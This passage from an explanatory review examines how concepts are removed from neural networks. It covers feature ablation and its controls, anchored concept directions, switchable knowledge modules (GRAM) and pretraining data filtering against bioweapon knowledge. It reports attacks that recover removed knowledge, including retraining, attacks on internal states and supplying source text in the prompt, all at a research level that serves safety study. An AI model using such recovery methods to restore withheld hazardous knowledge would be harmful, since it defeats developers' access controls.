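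A second sign is that the effect grows with the amount removed. When *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the share of material to unlearn from 10% to 50%, accuracy falls from about 75% to below 50%, while the unmodified model stays near 85%. The pattern holds over five random seeds, and the study concludes that the model progressively loses the targeted knowledge. The consistent pattern rules out random variation, but general damage to the model would also grow with more unlearning. The comparison with the unmodified model can't rule out such damage, because that model had no unlearning at all. A better comparison would be the modified model's accuracy on unrelated subjects as the amount of unlearning increases.

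*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) provides that kind of comparison by pairing each feature with random features of similar strength at the same positions in the text. It scores how consistently the feature does more damage than its controls, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that it always does. The score was 0.27 to 0.43 for the weakest quarter of features and 0.69 to 0.83 for the strongest. Because the controls grow stronger too, general damage is an unlikely explanation for the increase. (On Ahmad and colleagues' account, even zeroing the same neuron gives a different dose on different prompts, so the amount has to be measured on each one.)

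A third sign is that the result repeats with a different SAE. SAE training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, and two seeds can produce quite different features from the same model. If deleting one SAE's Harry Potter features removes the concept and deleting another's doesn't, the result depends partly on which SAE was used.

The most direct test so far is on image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors, and not on language models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings. The settings used two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and varied the layer and the number of features. Li paired each feature with the one in another SAE whose direction was most similar, under a rule that each feature gets only one partner. Li then deleted the two separately and compared how the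 encoder's output changed. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change from deleting the feature and $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$ the change from deleting its partner, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. For example, a partner whose deletion has the same effect at half the strength just passes.

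| Setting | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 58% |

These rates are far above chance. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained features, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random directions. But in two of the settings, most deletions didn't carry over. A similar direction didn't guarantee that a deletion would carry over either. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 closely matched pairs failed.

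A concept could also be one feature in one SAE and several in another. Li tested this by replacing the partner feature with a weighted combination of the second SAE's features, which raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 304 to 345 at layer 6. Gerasimov and colleagues, whom Li cites, found that groups of directions can recur across seeds where single features don't. A more useful test for a language model is therefore to repeat the whole removal with several SAEs, choosing the features afresh each time, and check whether the same questions survive.

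### Whether a concept matters, and how

Even a well-controlled ablation answers a narrow question. Geiger and colleagues make this precise by describing concept erasure as a simple causal model with three variables. They are the input $x$, the output $y$, and a switch $z$ that is 1 if the concept is erased:

$$y = \begin{cases} A(x) & \text{if } z = 1 \text{ and } x \text{ involves the concept} \\ \text{the normal output} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

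$A(x)$ is the impaired behaviour researchers expect after ablating a concept. Without the concept "dog", for instance, a model should write inaccurate captions for pictures of dogs and normal ones for everything else. If the ablation has this result, the model was using the concept. But $A(x)$ has no variable for the concept or its possible values, so it can't represent what the model did with the concept.

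Two hypothetical models both answer "Hogwarts" when asked which school Harry Potter attends. The first retrieves the school linked to the character. The second uses his name only as a sign that the text is about wizards, then gives the most famous school of magic. Erasing the concept makes both fail, but a researcher could tell them apart by replacing the model's representation of Harry with that of Viktor Krum, who attends Durmstrang, another school of magic in the same novels. The first model should then answer "Durmstrang", while the second should still answer "Hogwarts".

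Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Deng and colleagues did something similar when they replaced China with Nigeria, and the model then gave Nigerian languages in its answers. That experiment therefore shows more about how the model uses a country than deleting the China features does.

Huang ranks claims about a part of a model from weakest to strongest: it correlates with a behaviour, a probe can read the behaviour from it, intervening on it affects the behaviour, the effect is specific to that behaviour, and its role in the mechanism is known. In GPT-2, intervening on the five heads had a larger effect than matched controls on new examples, but the evidence doesn't establish that the effect is specific. Most concept removals have even less support because they lack a matched control, so researchers can't tell whether deleting other parts would have had the same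 effect.

An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because either the model may not use the deleted part, or a backup may have taken over. Researchers can look for backups by deleting parts in pairs. But testing every pair among the 352,256 neurons of Llama 2 7B would take about 62 billion ablations, and a concept spread over dozens of neurons could survive all of them.

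## Models trained to keep a concept in one place

If removed concepts leak because models spread them over many shared parts, a concept that never spread during training should be easier to remove, with less leakage and less damage. Some researchers have tested this by deciding before training where a concept should go. Others have filtered one out of the training data, which shows what a model can do when it has had little chance to learn the concept.

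### A reserved direction for red

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) uses a small network that copies colours. An encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values into a vector of four or five numbers, which the network rescales to length 1. A decoder then tries to reproduce the colour from that vector. Since all the vectors have the same length, only their direction represents the colour, and each colour is a point on a sphere.

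The researchers added two penalties to the usual training. One pushes colours apart if their directions nearly coincide. The other, called an anchor, pulls labelled examples of red towards a fixed direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0, 0, 0)$. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the direction for a labelled colour, the anchor penalty is $1 - \mathbf{z} \cdot \mathbf{v}$, which is zero when the two coincide. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had a label. The researchers deliberately made the labels unreliable, so even pure red got one only 8% of the time. In the first design, they also pulled vivid colours towards the plane of the first two numbers, where the colours formed a wheel.

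They first removed red by projection while the network ran. The error on red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 that a network would get by answering mid-grey. Lime and purple didn't change, and colours near red changed in proportion to the square of their similarity to it:

$$\text{error} \propto (\mathbf{z} \cdot \mathbf{v})^2$$

Here $\mathbf{z} \cdot \mathbf{v}$ is the colour's cosine similarity to red, and its square is the share of signal that projection removes from any overlapping concept. This rule fitted the selected network with $R^2 = 0.99$, and $R^2$ averaged 0.95 over 60 training runs. However, Fraser and Wielopolski tested the rule with their own formula for the similarity between two colours, in place of the cosine inside the network.

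The researchers then tried to remove red permanently by zeroing the weights that write and read the first number. This raised the error on red by 0.33, but it also raised the error on cyan by 0.34. Cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel, so it probably lay at the other end of the same axis. Projection had spared cyan because the full version of their formula acts only on states that point towards red, whereas zeroing the weights deletes both ends of the axis.

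A second design reserves the axis for red. It pushes every colour, including red, off the axis early in training and later lets the anchor pull red back. With this design, zeroing the same weights raised the error on red by 0.34, about what a random colour would give, and left cyan unchanged.

This is good evidence that a concept with a dimension to itself can be deleted cleanly, but the reported network was the most selective of the best runs. Across all 60 runs, the fit between error and similarity averaged 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The second network also had an extra dimension and different hidden layers, and its training didn't draw vivid colours into a plane that included the red axis. Any of these changes might have helped preserve cyan.

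### What colours can't show about language

The colour experiment gives more evidence about damage than about leakage. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether an attacker could recover red after the deletion. They warn that the encoder might produce unusually small numbers for red inputs before the rescaling, which would reveal that something was missing, just as a reading of zero identified Tuesday.

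Red is also a much simpler target than Harry Potter. It is close to a single direction, and the network has no facts about other colours that it could use to reconstruct red. In a language model, the residual stream could carry a concept outside the dimension reserved for it, or attention could copy the concept from earlier words in the prompt. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a 2026 post about the method, lists both as open problems. It suggests reserving more dimensions than a concept seems to need when nobody knows the concept's shape, but calls this speculative.

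Labels would also be harder to assign. Anyone can calculate how red a colour is, but people could disagree about whether a review of a boarding-school novel is about Harry Potter. Even for colours, the researchers had to vary the strength of each penalty by hand during training, because they found no fixed settings that worked. Anchoring hundreds of concepts at once might create conflicts that don't arise with one colour.

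### Switchable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for confining knowledge in language models, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The team wanted developers to be able to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else, without training two models. Most of the team worked at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic.

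GRAM adds small groups of neurons to every MLP layer, with one group, or module, for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(\mathbf{h}_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the general-purpose MLP, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The general part is always on.

When the model trains on a virology paper, it predicts the text using both the virology module and its general weights, which include the attention heads and embeddings. The paper always updates the module but only sometimes updates the general weights. Ordinary text updates the general weights, and a random module is occasionally included so that the model works well whichever modules are on. After training, a developer removes virology by switching off its module.

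The researchers measured how well a model predicts text on each subject and converted the result into a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict that text equally well. A ratio of 0.77 means the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did 77% of the way through its training. It doesn't mean the model has kept 77% of the knowledge, since most of what a model learns early on is general language.

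Their first test trained models with 26 million parameters on about two million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The table compares GRAM with filtering, which trains a separate model for each combination of topics, and with LoRA, which trains a model on the other 44 topics and then adds small adapters for the four. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The last column shows the ratio after brief retraining on the removed topics.

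| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Switching off a GRAM module had almost the same effect as never training on the topic. GRAM's ratio rose by 0.09 after retraining, but so did the ratio for the filtered models, which had no knowledge of the topic to recover. GRAM's rise therefore looks like new learning, while MaxEnt's rise to 0.98 looks much more like the return of suppressed knowledge. LoRA removed the most but was clearly worse on the general topics.

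The models' stories fit this reading. One prompt described a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The ordinary model continued with a spaceship and a green alien. With its alien module off, GRAM wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model, which never trained on the alien stories, also produced a robot, so GRAM's robots need not be a remnant of the deleted topic.

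### Letting the concept spread

The best test of whether distribution causes leakage is an experiment by Roland and colleagues, who varied how often they trained the general weights on the four special topics. When they never did so, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.69, or 0.78 after retraining. These figures rose to 0.89 and 0.97 when the general weights were always trained on those topics. So the more the model could spread a topic beyond its module, the more of that topic survived the module's removal.

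Spreading the topics also improved the model on other topics, raising the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general topics and from 0.88 to 1.04 on kept topics. Some of the increase on removed topics may therefore come from a better general model, not from knowledge of those topics. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the ratio rose by 0.20 on removed topics and only 0.07 on general topics. The experiment also shows that confinement has a drawback, because the shared weights improve when they can learn from every story.

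The second test used models with 800 million parameters and four real subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. The training data had about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on both kept and removed subjects, while retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal. Switching GRAM's four modules on or off gives 16 versions of one model. Several modules worked well together even though they had never all been on at once during training, whereas LoRA's adapters interfered with one another when combined.

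GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the training data for models with 400 million parameters. Filtering treats unlabelled virology papers as general text, and its ratio on removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM trains all its parts on unlabelled text, and its ratio was 0.60. They suggest that once a module specializes in virology, unlabelled virology papers mostly change that module too, but they haven't tested this explanation directly. They also hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss the papers that are hardest to recognize, which might be the ones that overlap most with general knowledge.

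Models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and the larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. The evidence for the largest models is thinner, with only one run at 2 billion parameters and one at 5 billion.

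All these results measure next-word prediction, and nobody knows yet what happens when a developer trains such a model to follow instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model. It also warns that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. Lisp is fairly easy to separate from other text, but before training a module for Harry Potter, someone would have to decide whether a film review or a biography of Rowling belongs in it.

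### Models that never saw the material

Filtering is the standard that GRAM tries to match, but in practice it has had mixed success. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of Anthropic models. They scored every training document with a classifier, discarded those above a threshold, and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on four-choice questions about hazardous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the reduction is

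$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

Two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained after filtering. The classifier may have missed relevant documents, the model may have worked out answers from ordinary science, or the questions may have contained clues. The unfiltered model was less than nine points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove.

At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, filtering did not significantly lower scores on their tests of harmless knowledge. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Filtering can therefore weaken neighbouring knowledge even if no one edits the model, because the documents that teach a dangerous fact often teach harmless ones too.

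O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered more heavily. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. Their strong filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. Their weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the last stage it used a classifier to keep the flagged documents that seemed harmless.

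The filtered models scored at chance on questions that didn't list the possible answers, but above chance on multiple-choice questions. They showed no apparent overall loss outside biology. Attacks on the models' internal states raised scores on multiple choice but not on the other format, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for choosing among options.

The filtered models also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. This test was much harder than GRAM's, which used about half a million tokens per subject at 800 million parameters. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal states on unwanted topics. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if circuit breaking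 had hidden knowledge that the filtered models never had.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any special knowledge. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. Harry Potter has plenty of precise facts, but they also appear in many texts besides the novels.

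### What the models can still infer

A model trained without text on a subject can still use such text when it appears in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from scientific papers. Their models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer, so they had learned enough biology and general language to use it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

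A model can predict much of a virology paper without knowing virology. Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module mainly affected a few specialized words in a sentence, while the model could still predict most of the others. This explains why even filtered models had ratios well above zero on topics they had never seen. Larger models may have performed better in absolute terms on removed subjects for the same reason, or because they were better at inferring facts about viruses from the biology they kept. A measure of average prediction can't distinguish these explanations.

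Confining a fact to one module doesn't stop a model from deducing it from other facts it retains. A model could still work out that Ron and Ginny are siblings from facts about their parents, even if every document that says they are siblings had trained only a module that is now off. The model would have no hidden copy of the removed fact, so neither a better module nor a search for leftover neurons would prevent the deduction. Researchers can measure how often this happens by filtering the training data to produce a comparison model trained on the supporting facts but never on the removed one.
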